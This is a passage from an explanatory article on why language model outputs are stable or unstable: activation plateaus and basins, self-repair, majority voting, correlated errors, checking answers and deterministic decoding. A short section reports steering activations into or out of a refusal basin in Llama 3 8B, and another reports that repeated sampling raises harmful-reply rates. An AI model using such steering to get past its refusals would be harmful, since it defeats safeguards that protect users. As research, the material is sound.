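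Between the similar prompts "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the smallest model's output changed almost in proportion to the input. If the layers simply returned every mixture to the nearest word, this pair would have shown a jump, as dissimilar pairs did. Janiak and colleagues suggest that both prompts lie in the same stable region. The difference between the prompts is small compared with a move to another region, but it still affects the output. In larger models, similar and dissimilar pairs behaved more alike, perhaps because these models make finer distinctions.

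### Why a network might need to correct itself

There is a theoretical reason to expect language models to correct errors in their activations. Researchers often assume that a model represents each feature, or concept it tracks, as a direction in its residual stream. A 4,096-dimensional space has room for only 4,096 perpendicular directions. If a model tracks more features than that, their directions must overlap slightly, which is called superposition.

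Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/64. If 100 features are active at full strength and the overlaps are random, an inactive feature will typically appear to have a strength of √100/64, or about 0.16, instead of zero. A layer that computes with these values passes the error on. It could avoid this by rounding weak values to zero and strong ones to one, much as a logic gate does.

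Hänni and colleagues argued in 2024 that a network needs some form of error correction to compute with features in superposition. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, turned this into a test. If the network corrects errors, it should preserve a change to its activations along one feature's direction, because that change resembles a real signal. A change of the same size spread over several features produces only a weak signal for each, which the network should suppress.

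### Measuring how special a direction is

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim pushed activations along two directions at right angles, and along mixtures of them, until the model's response passed a set threshold. If the components of the push along the two directions are x and y, each measured relative to the push needed in that direction alone, the boundary of the plateau roughly follows

|x|ᵖ + |y|ᵖ = 1

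With p = 2, the boundary is a circle, so only the overall size of the push matters and mixtures are as effective as pure directions. With p above 2, the boundary bulges outwards, because mixtures need a larger push. An even mixture of size r has r/√2 along each direction, which gives

r = 2^(1/2 − 1/p)

The even mixture therefore needs a push 5 percent larger than a pure direction if p is 2.3, 12 percent larger if p is 3, and at most 41 percent larger for any p.

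A value of 2 would rule out the kind of correction that superposition needs, because the response would have at most as many independent directions of sensitivity as the residual stream has dimensions. It could not single out more features than dimensions.

The researchers built directions for 33 concepts and languages by comparing average activations on matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They changed the activations after an early layer and measured the response near the end of the network. The table gives the average p for these and other directions in Gemma-2-9B.

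| Directions | Average p | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts, from matched prompts | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 |
| Features found by a sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 |
| Directions chosen for their large effect on later layers | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 |
| Differences between unrelated prompts | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 |
| Directions in which activations vary most | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 |
| Random directions | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 |

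(A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to split activations into separate, often interpretable parts.)

Half of the concept pairs had a p above 2.30, and the result held in six models from different developers. As the researchers rotated the concept directions towards random ones, p fell steadily to 2. The comparison with unrelated prompts is the most informative because its directions are also differences between real activations but don't correspond to a shared concept. The directions chosen for their large effect are weaker evidence because a search for peak effects tends to find directions whose mixtures have less effect.

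An exponent of p = 2.3 makes only a small difference for a mixture of two concepts, but the effect could add up when noise is spread over many features. If the same formula held for an even mixture of 100 features, that mixture would need a push 100^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as a pure direction would, or 35 percent larger with p = 2.3. The real exponent may also be higher, because the measured directions probably match the model's features only roughly. In a small artificial network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions and between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions that matched them imperfectly. That network differs a lot from a language model, so its exact values are weak evidence for the exponent in language models.

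A high p is also not enough to identify a feature. In preliminary tests, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with the highest p and found some that didn't otherwise behave like features.

### Basins for refusals and languages

In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) mapped larger parts of the activation space. They rotated a vector through a full circle, ran it through a few layers, and measured how fast the output moved at each angle. Where the output moves slowly, the layers keep nearby activations relatively close together. They call these areas basins.

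In models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, activations from real text lay in basins, and the path between two of them usually crossed a barrier where the output changed quickly. Artificial activations with the same average and pattern of variation usually shared one basin, with no barrier between them. Barrier height alone distinguished real pairs from artificial ones almost perfectly. Matching these statistics is therefore not enough to reproduce the basin structure.

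The growth rate of the artificial activations also gradually approached that of real ones as they passed through the layers, although many shrank at first, where real activations grow. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction. The result shows that later layers affected the two kinds of vector more similarly, but not that any artificial vector reached a state that real text would produce.

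Their clearest link to behaviour involves refusals. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, they found a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Many token positions had two basins along this direction. The model's activations lay in one basin when it answered "Why is the sky blue?" and in the other when it refused "How do I poison someone?" Moving only the first token's activation in the harmless reply into the refusal basin made the model refuse. The activations of the following tokens then fell in the refusal basin without further changes.

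This might help explain why Larsen found that models respond to most harmful requests the same way every time. Requests that models sometimes refuse and sometimes help with could start close to the barrier. But the published maps cover one model and two example requests, and nobody seems to have measured how close to the barrier these inconsistently refused requests start.

English, Chinese and Greek text occupied separate basins in Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers can make the model continue English text in Chinese by adding a fixed vector to its activations, a method called steering. Finlayson and colleagues predicted that this works best when the activation lands at the slowest point of the neighbouring basin. On 10,000 tokens of web text, aiming for that point made a Chinese token the most likely one 77.9 percent of the time, compared with 74.8 percent for the best fixed steering strength. The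 gain is small but statistically significant, so knowing the basins helps somewhat in predicting what the model writes.

The term "error-correcting" is stronger than these measurements support. Error correction requires a disturbed state to move closer to the original one. A basin is an area where differences grow less than in the surroundings, but they may still grow.

### Repair after removing a part

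Other experiments remove part of a network instead of slightly changing its activations. McGrath and colleagues (2023) and Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied self-repair, in which later parts of a language model can change their output to make up for some of the loss.

Self-repair suggests that models have some redundancy, but part of it could be a side effect of normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before each layer reads it. Suppose two components write contributions of 3 and 4 in directions at right angles, for a total length of 5. After rescaling to length one, the contributions are 0.6 and 0.8. If an experimenter removes the first component, rescaling raises the second one's contribution from 0.8 to 1.0, a 25 percent increase that doesn't involve detecting or correcting an error.

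Removing a component also disturbs a model's activations much more than rounding does, so a model that compensates for a missing component does not necessarily correct rounding errors.

### Other explanations for robustness

A disturbance can also lose its effect through dilution. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, which usually makes the stream vector longer. If a disturbance has length 1 and the stream has length 10, the disturbance is 10 percent as long as the stream. If later layers lengthen the stream to 100 without affecting the disturbance, that figure falls to 1 percent. The next layer rescales the stream before using it, so the disturbance has a tenth of its former effect even though it hasn't shrunk in the stream itself.

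Jones found signs that later layers in large models dilute early disturbances by enlarging the residual stream. In Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.1-8B, the effect of a change to the input grew at about the same rate as the residual stream. In Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B, the stream grew much faster than the effect. This may be part of why larger models look more robust.

Dilution could also contribute to a recovery that Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) observed in Llama 3.1 8B, reported in *Transformer Dynamics*. They moved the residual stream to distant points at various layers and followed its path in a two-dimensional summary. The path returned towards its usual course after moves in the middle layers, but often ended up far away after moves at the first layer or near the last. They tested only one prompt, and they caution that such large moves may not show how a model responds to small changes.

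But dilution can't explain all the results. It weakens a useful signal as much as noise, so on its own it would not make concept directions more effective than their mixtures. It would also produce a gradual response rather than a flat stretch followed by a jump.

A plateau may be learned robustness. A good predictor should give similar outputs for similar inputs and change its prediction when the meaning changes. This would produce flat regions and boundaries without a separate mechanism for removing errors. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim accept this possibility, but say the special status of concept directions would still need explaining.

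They also suggest that real activations may lie on a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the whole space. Layers might correct some errors by pushing a disturbed activation back onto this surface. But an error along the surface would look like another natural activation and would survive, as with the pixel voltage. The gradual change between "mist" and "dust" fits this account.

### Why can a last-bit difference still change the text?

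Language models can still write fluent text after very large disturbances to their activations. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated Gemma-2-9B's activations 30 degrees towards the concept of poverty, the model wrote a fluent continuation about a man with no money for food. But even a rounding difference in the last bit can make two greedy runs diverge.

These results are compatible because a plateau shrinks a difference without erasing it. Suppose the layers reduce a disturbance's effect on the margin from 0.1 to 0.001. Neither amount could flip a token with a margin of 3, but even the reduced effect could flip one with a margin of 0.0005. Islam and colleagues saw only tiny disturbances disappear completely, and ordinary rounding removed them.

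A model's layers can't correct errors that arise when the model computes the logits, because that step comes after the last layer. This step involves long sums and rounding. If the top two logits are almost equal, a single rounding error here can change which token ranks first.

Unlike plateaus, the boundaries between regions amplify small changes in an activation. If almost all of the change in output between two prompts happens in the middle tenth of the path, the output changes about ten times as fast there as it does on average. An activation close to a boundary is therefore more sensitive than it would be in a model with no plateaus. As training makes the boundaries sharper, this amplification should become stronger but affect fewer activations.

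Some near ties do not lie on such a boundary. A model may give "Queens" and "New York City" almost equal scores, so its text can differ between two runs even though its activations stay nearly the same.

The experiments also measure different things. A plateau describes the response to one change at one token, often as a median over many prompts, whereas an exact match between two long texts depends on every token.

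### Do the conditions for error correction hold?

The conditions that explain reliability in digital circuits hold much more clearly for the choice of a token than for the layers before it.

| Condition | Choosing a token | Activations inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| Valid states with gaps between them | Yes, one stored vector per token | In part: barriers separate many activations, but similar ones can change gradually |
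| Disturbed states return before errors build up | Yes for the next input, but not for cached values | Uncertain: the effect of a disturbance shrinks, but a return to the original state is unproven |
| Errors too small to reach the wrong state | Usually, except near ties | Probably for rounding on a plateau, but not near a boundary |
| Enough redundancy and reliable correcting parts | Yes, unless the software that picks the token is faulty | Some redundancy, but the correcting layers also round |

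Most experiments on plateaus measure the output at one late layer, or compare how much different regions of activation space stretch. A more direct test of error correction would follow a small disturbance from layer to layer and measure its absolute size, its share of the residual stream and its effect on the margin. If only its share shrank, dilution would be the better explanation. There would be much stronger evidence of correction if its absolute size shrank while real features kept their strength.

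Even then, correction might not be why most tokens stay the same despite rounding errors. In the test by Khan and R, most margins were far wider than any at which two texts first diverged, so most tokens might have stayed the same without correction. Correction would matter only if rounding errors would otherwise grow much larger through the layers. Researchers could check this by weakening a model's plateaus while keeping its margins the same, and counting how many more tokens change.

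## Can voting, checking or removing randomness make a model reliable?

Users can add error correction from outside the model, most simply by asking the same question several times and keeping the most common answer. If a model gets a question right 70 percent of the time, the majority of five independent samples is right 84 percent of the time. But if it is right only 40 percent of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, the majority is right only 32 percent of the time.

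The table shows what this does to a 100-question test with 50 questions of each kind. All figures except the number of samples are percentages or percentage points.

| Samples per question | Right on 70% questions | Right on 40% questions | Average score | Standard deviation of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 40 | 55 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 84 | 32 | 58 | 4.2 |
| 25 | 98 | 15 | 57 | 2.7 |
| 101 | 100 | 2 | 51 | 1.0 |

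Each increase in votes in the table makes the score steadier, but the average rises slightly and then falls below its starting point. This is because voting makes the model's most common answer more likely to win, even when that answer is wrong. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) describes earlier work that found the same rise and fall in practice and also attributed it to a mixture of easy and hard questions.

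### When the right answer wins the vote

The right answer can win with less than half the votes, as long as every other answer gets fewer. If a model is right 40 percent of the time and its mistakes are spread evenly over six wrong answers, each wrong answer comes up only 10 percent of the time, and a vote over enough samples will almost always be right.

Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced the method for language models in 2022 as self-consistency. The model writes several chains of reasoning, and only the final answers count as votes. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), 40 samples raised the GSM8K accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large Google model, from 56.5 to 74.4 percent. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) attributes the gain to each chain failing at a different point. GSM8K probably suits the method well because its answers are numbers, so wrong votes can be spread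 across many values.

Mistakes can spread across fewer wrong answers on multiple-choice questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two families of small models on the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond. Voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6 percent of the questions for one family and 65.7 percent for the other. These shares don't give the effect on the average score, since a question where that chance drops from 10 percent to zero counts as much as one where it drops from 45 percent. One of the families, Llama, also scored close to chance before voting.

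Ideally, a system would vote only on questions where voting helps. Choosing the best number of samples for each question with hindsight would have raised accuracy by 14 to 17 points over a single sample, although part of that gain comes from fitting chance results. Rules based on how much the samples agreed captured almost none of that gain. Agreement was a poor guide to correctness, so these rules changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points compared with always taking 64 votes.

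Reasoning before answering may make this problem worse. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched a reasoning mode on and off in the same models and collected 74,944 samples on five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. If each comparison were a coin toss, the chance of this would be 1 in 1,024.

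The loss in overall accuracy was smaller than this suggests, because reasoning also left fewer questions where a vote could change the result. Althoubi also tried weighting the votes, for example by the model's confidence. Weighting did not clearly beat a plain majority in any of 280 combinations of method, model and dataset. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5 percent of the time, and the weighted vote was right in 56.3 percent of the remaining cases, so weighting could have raised accuracy by at most 0.8 percentage points on average.

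### Do different samples and models make the same mistakes?

Samples drawn with separate seeds are independent only in the sense that one draw doesn't affect another. They come from the same model and answer the same question, so whatever makes the question hard for the model affects all of them. Wang found a U-shaped spread of difficulty in 2025. With that spread, differences between questions account for half the variance of a single right-or-wrong result, so the results of two samples on the same question have a correlation of 0.5 across the test.

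Suppose such a model scores 70 percent and each question has one tempting wrong answer. Five votes raise the score only to 72 percent, and more votes can't raise it above 73 percent. If all the questions were equally hard, five votes would raise it to 84 percent. Voting helps so little because about 70 percent of the model's wrong answers are to questions it gets wrong more than half the time.

Using different models helps less than one might hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong:

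| Source of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same basic design more often gave the same wrong answer. So did more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed. Errors in the answer key may explain some of this agreement, because two models that both gave the correct answer would be counted as sharing a mistake. People and models are also both more likely to pick some wrong options than others.

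Forecasts show the same pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. At that correlation, averaging the three forecasts reduces the typical error by only about 8 percent, compared with 42 percent if their errors were independent. The study cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but the comparison may not be fair. Part of each error comes from how the event happened to turn out, which is the same for everyone who answers the question, so even excellent forecasters make correlated errors.

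Rewording the prompt is another way to vary the answers. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* cites an argument that this doesn't raise the maximum accuracy that voting can reach, because the errors remain just as correlated.

### A vote at every step

The strongest case for voting comes from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), which used GPT-4.1 mini to solve the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves.

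The system calls the model afresh for each move. The prompt contains a strategy for the puzzle, the current position and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. Because the prompt doesn't include a long history, earlier mistakes can't influence the model in the way Sinha and colleagues observed. Software collects answers until one is ahead of every other by k votes, then passes the position from that answer to the next call.

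If each answer is right with probability p and there is only one rival, the right answer wins with probability

P(right) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

The puzzle is solved only if every vote succeeds, so the chance of solving it is this probability raised to the power of 1,048,575, as shown in the table.

| Error rate per answer | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 0 | 35% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |
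| 1% | about 0 | about 0 | 34% | 98.9% |

Even with an error rate of 10 percent, a lead of eight votes would give a 98 percent chance of success. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks need few extra votes per step.

Meyerson and colleagues found an error rate of around 1 in 1,000 for short answers and chose k = 3. The system then completed the puzzle without error. At that error rate, it needs just over three valid answers per step, or a little more than three million for the whole puzzle. A cheap model without a reasoning mode was good enough, and they estimated that using it saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models they considered.

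This depends on voting on each move. If a model had to write 1,000 moves at a time with a 1 percent error rate per move, only about one answer in 23,000 would be entirely correct, and several answers would be unlikely to match. Similarly, triplicated computers benefit from frequent votes because each vote stops errors before they can combine.

The formula assumes that the right answer is the most likely one at every step. A single step where the model usually makes the same mistake would ruin the solution, and requiring a larger lead in the vote would make that failure more certain. In an early check, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 steps and found none that it got wrong both times. But at an error rate of 1 in 1,000, each run would contain only about ten errors, so this check could easily miss a few steps that the model usually gets wrong.

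The full run did contain some shared errors. If errors were independent, the first two answers should both have been wrong on only one or two steps, but this happened much more often when the software accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10 percent of the time. The final system therefore discarded answers of more than 750 tokens and any with the wrong format. This removed some of the shared errors, although one step still took 18 rounds of voting.

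The main objection is that the puzzle is unusually well suited to the method. The prompt supplies the strategy, each step has one correct answer, and software can check whether two answers match exactly. A short conventional program could solve the whole puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues accept that they tested whether the model could carry out a known plan, not whether it could find one. They also report promising early results on multiplying large numbers, where the model had to break up the problem itself.

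Most agent tasks lack these advantages. Two good edits to a program can look completely different, and an agent may have to choose a plan before anyone knows what the steps are. Step-by-step voting can make a model extremely reliable if it is usually right at every step, but someone first has to divide the task into steps that the model usually gets right.

### Checking an answer instead of counting votes

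An outside test can reject an answer that most samples agree on. Software can run a program and compare its output with the expected result, and a proof checker can verify each line of a formal proof against the rules of logic. With a perfect test, one right answer among five samples is enough. For the question that the model gets right 40 percent of the time, testing five samples raises the chance of success to 92 percent, whereas voting among them lowers it to 32 percent.

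Real tests are imperfect. Suppose every right answer passes, a share a of wrong answers also passes, and the software keeps sampling until something passes. The accepted answer is then right with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)a)

With p = 0.4, 87 percent of accepted answers are correct if the test lets through a tenth of wrong answers, and 57 percent if it lets through half. The result also depends on which mistakes get through. If a program's tests don't include an empty list and the model's code usually fails on one, that mistake passes every time. A proof checker can confirm a proof but not that the formal statement means what the user intended.

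*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) gives a useful way to count the effects of checking. A change from the majority answer is a rescue if it replaces a wrong answer with a right one, and a regression if it does the opposite. The study uses competition mathematics to compare further reasoning by the same model, reasoning by another model, and running programs.

It is important to count both the answers a checker corrects and the ones it spoils, because the more answers the vote gets right, the more the checker can spoil. Suppose a checker corrects half of the wrong answers and spoils a tenth of the right ones. If the vote is right on 80 of 100 questions, the checker corrects 10 answers and spoils 8, so the score rises to 82. If the vote is right on 90, the checker corrects 5 and spoils 9, so the score falls to 86.

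Checking an answer with another language model is weaker than testing the result, because the second model may make the same mistake. When Kim and colleagues used one model as a judge, marking other models' answers against its own, models less accurate than the judge scored too high. The judge accepted wrong answers that matched its own.

A good check could help an agent on tasks where it succeeds in some attempts but not all. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested an agent based on GPT-5 on ordinary desktop tasks. It succeeded at least once in ten attempts on about 78 percent of tasks, but in all ten on only about 36 percent. With a perfect check and up to ten attempts, the agent could therefore complete about 78 percent of tasks, provided that failed attempts do no lasting harm.

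### What does removing randomness buy?

When a model's output is deterministic, an engineer who finds an error in a reply can run the same request again, see the same error, and check whether a repair worked. An auditor can confirm that a stored reply came from a particular model and prompt. Both tasks are hard when the same request can produce different replies.

Removing randomness does not make an answer more likely to be right. Batch-invariant kernels make the arithmetic round the same way each time, but when two tokens are nearly tied, consistent rounding does not favour the one that leads to the better answer. Greedy decoding changes which answers a model gives, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. A repeatable model can also be fragile, because a slightly reworded question is a new input and may get a different answer.

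If many people use the same deterministic system, they also get the same mistakes. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 90 percent of the time. If it samples a separate answer for each user, about one in ten gets a wrong answer, but if everyone gets the same fixed sample, either all users get the right answer or none do.

Kim and colleagues simulated hiring to illustrate the effect of shared decisions. In the simulation, every firm ranks the same applicants for the same job and interviews the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got no interview. If all 20 used the same deterministic model, they would interview the same people, and 75 percent of applicants would get no interview. Some of this overlap is reasonable, since some applicants suit the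 job better, but a shared model's errors would affect an applicant at every firm.

### Does deterministic decoding hide abilities and risks?

*Stochastic CHAOS*, a paper from January 2026, argues that deterministic inference should not be the default. It claims that greedy decoding hides abilities a model has and dangers it poses, and supports the claim by comparing single greedy replies with sets of samples:

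| Test | One greedy reply | Several samples | How the samples count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment and sarcasm | 8 to 22 points lower for most models | 8 to 22 points higher for most models | Majority of 16 |
| Summaries with set requirements, LLaMA-3 | 48% succeed | 64% succeed | Best of 8 |
| Reasoning, DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 67% right | 82% right | At least one of 16 is right |
| Harmful requests, DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 3% harmful | 28% harmful | At least one of 8 is harmful |

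It is unclear how many of these numbers are measurements. The values or results in the paper's reasoning and safety tables are captioned as simulated, and a chart of accuracy on the sentiment and sarcasm tests is captioned as a placeholder.

The comparisons also favour sampling. A question counts as solved if any of 16 answers is right, so a model gets credit even when it couldn't identify the right answer. One of the three reasoning tests has yes-or-no questions, for which 16 random guesses would almost always include the right answer. The summaries have a similar problem, because the software picked the best of eight using the same scores that decided success. Those scores include a comparison with a human-written reference summary, which a user who wants a new summary doesn't have.

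The safety figures compare one greedy reply with eight sampled replies. If at least one of the eight is harmful for 28 percent of requests, the average risk per sample could be as low as 3.5 percent, close to the 3 percent under greedy decoding. Sampling may therefore add little risk to each reply. But the risk across repeated samples still matters if users can ask again, and a single greedy test would miss it. Larsen's measurements support this narrower point, since refusals changed between runs much more often at temperature 1 than at temperature 0.

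The strongest objection to *Stochastic CHAOS* is that its evidence concerns greedy decoding, while the batch-invariant kernels it criticises also work with sampling. A tester can draw 1,000 samples on deterministic kernels, using a different seed for each and recording it. The samples show how often the model fails, and the tester can replay any dangerous reply exactly from its seed. The paper itself recommends fixed seeds for evaluation and accepts that regression tests, forensic audits and some reinforcement learning need exact repetition.

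This leaves a smaller disagreement about when repeatability is worth the slower generation. Repeatability also requires care with seeds, because running the same 1,000 seeds again on an unchanged system produces the same replies and adds no evidence about rare failures. Testers need new seeds to look for new failures and the old ones to check whether a repair worked. However, a repair can change the reply an old seed produces for reasons unrelated to the fault, so one clean replay doesn't show that the failure has become rarer.
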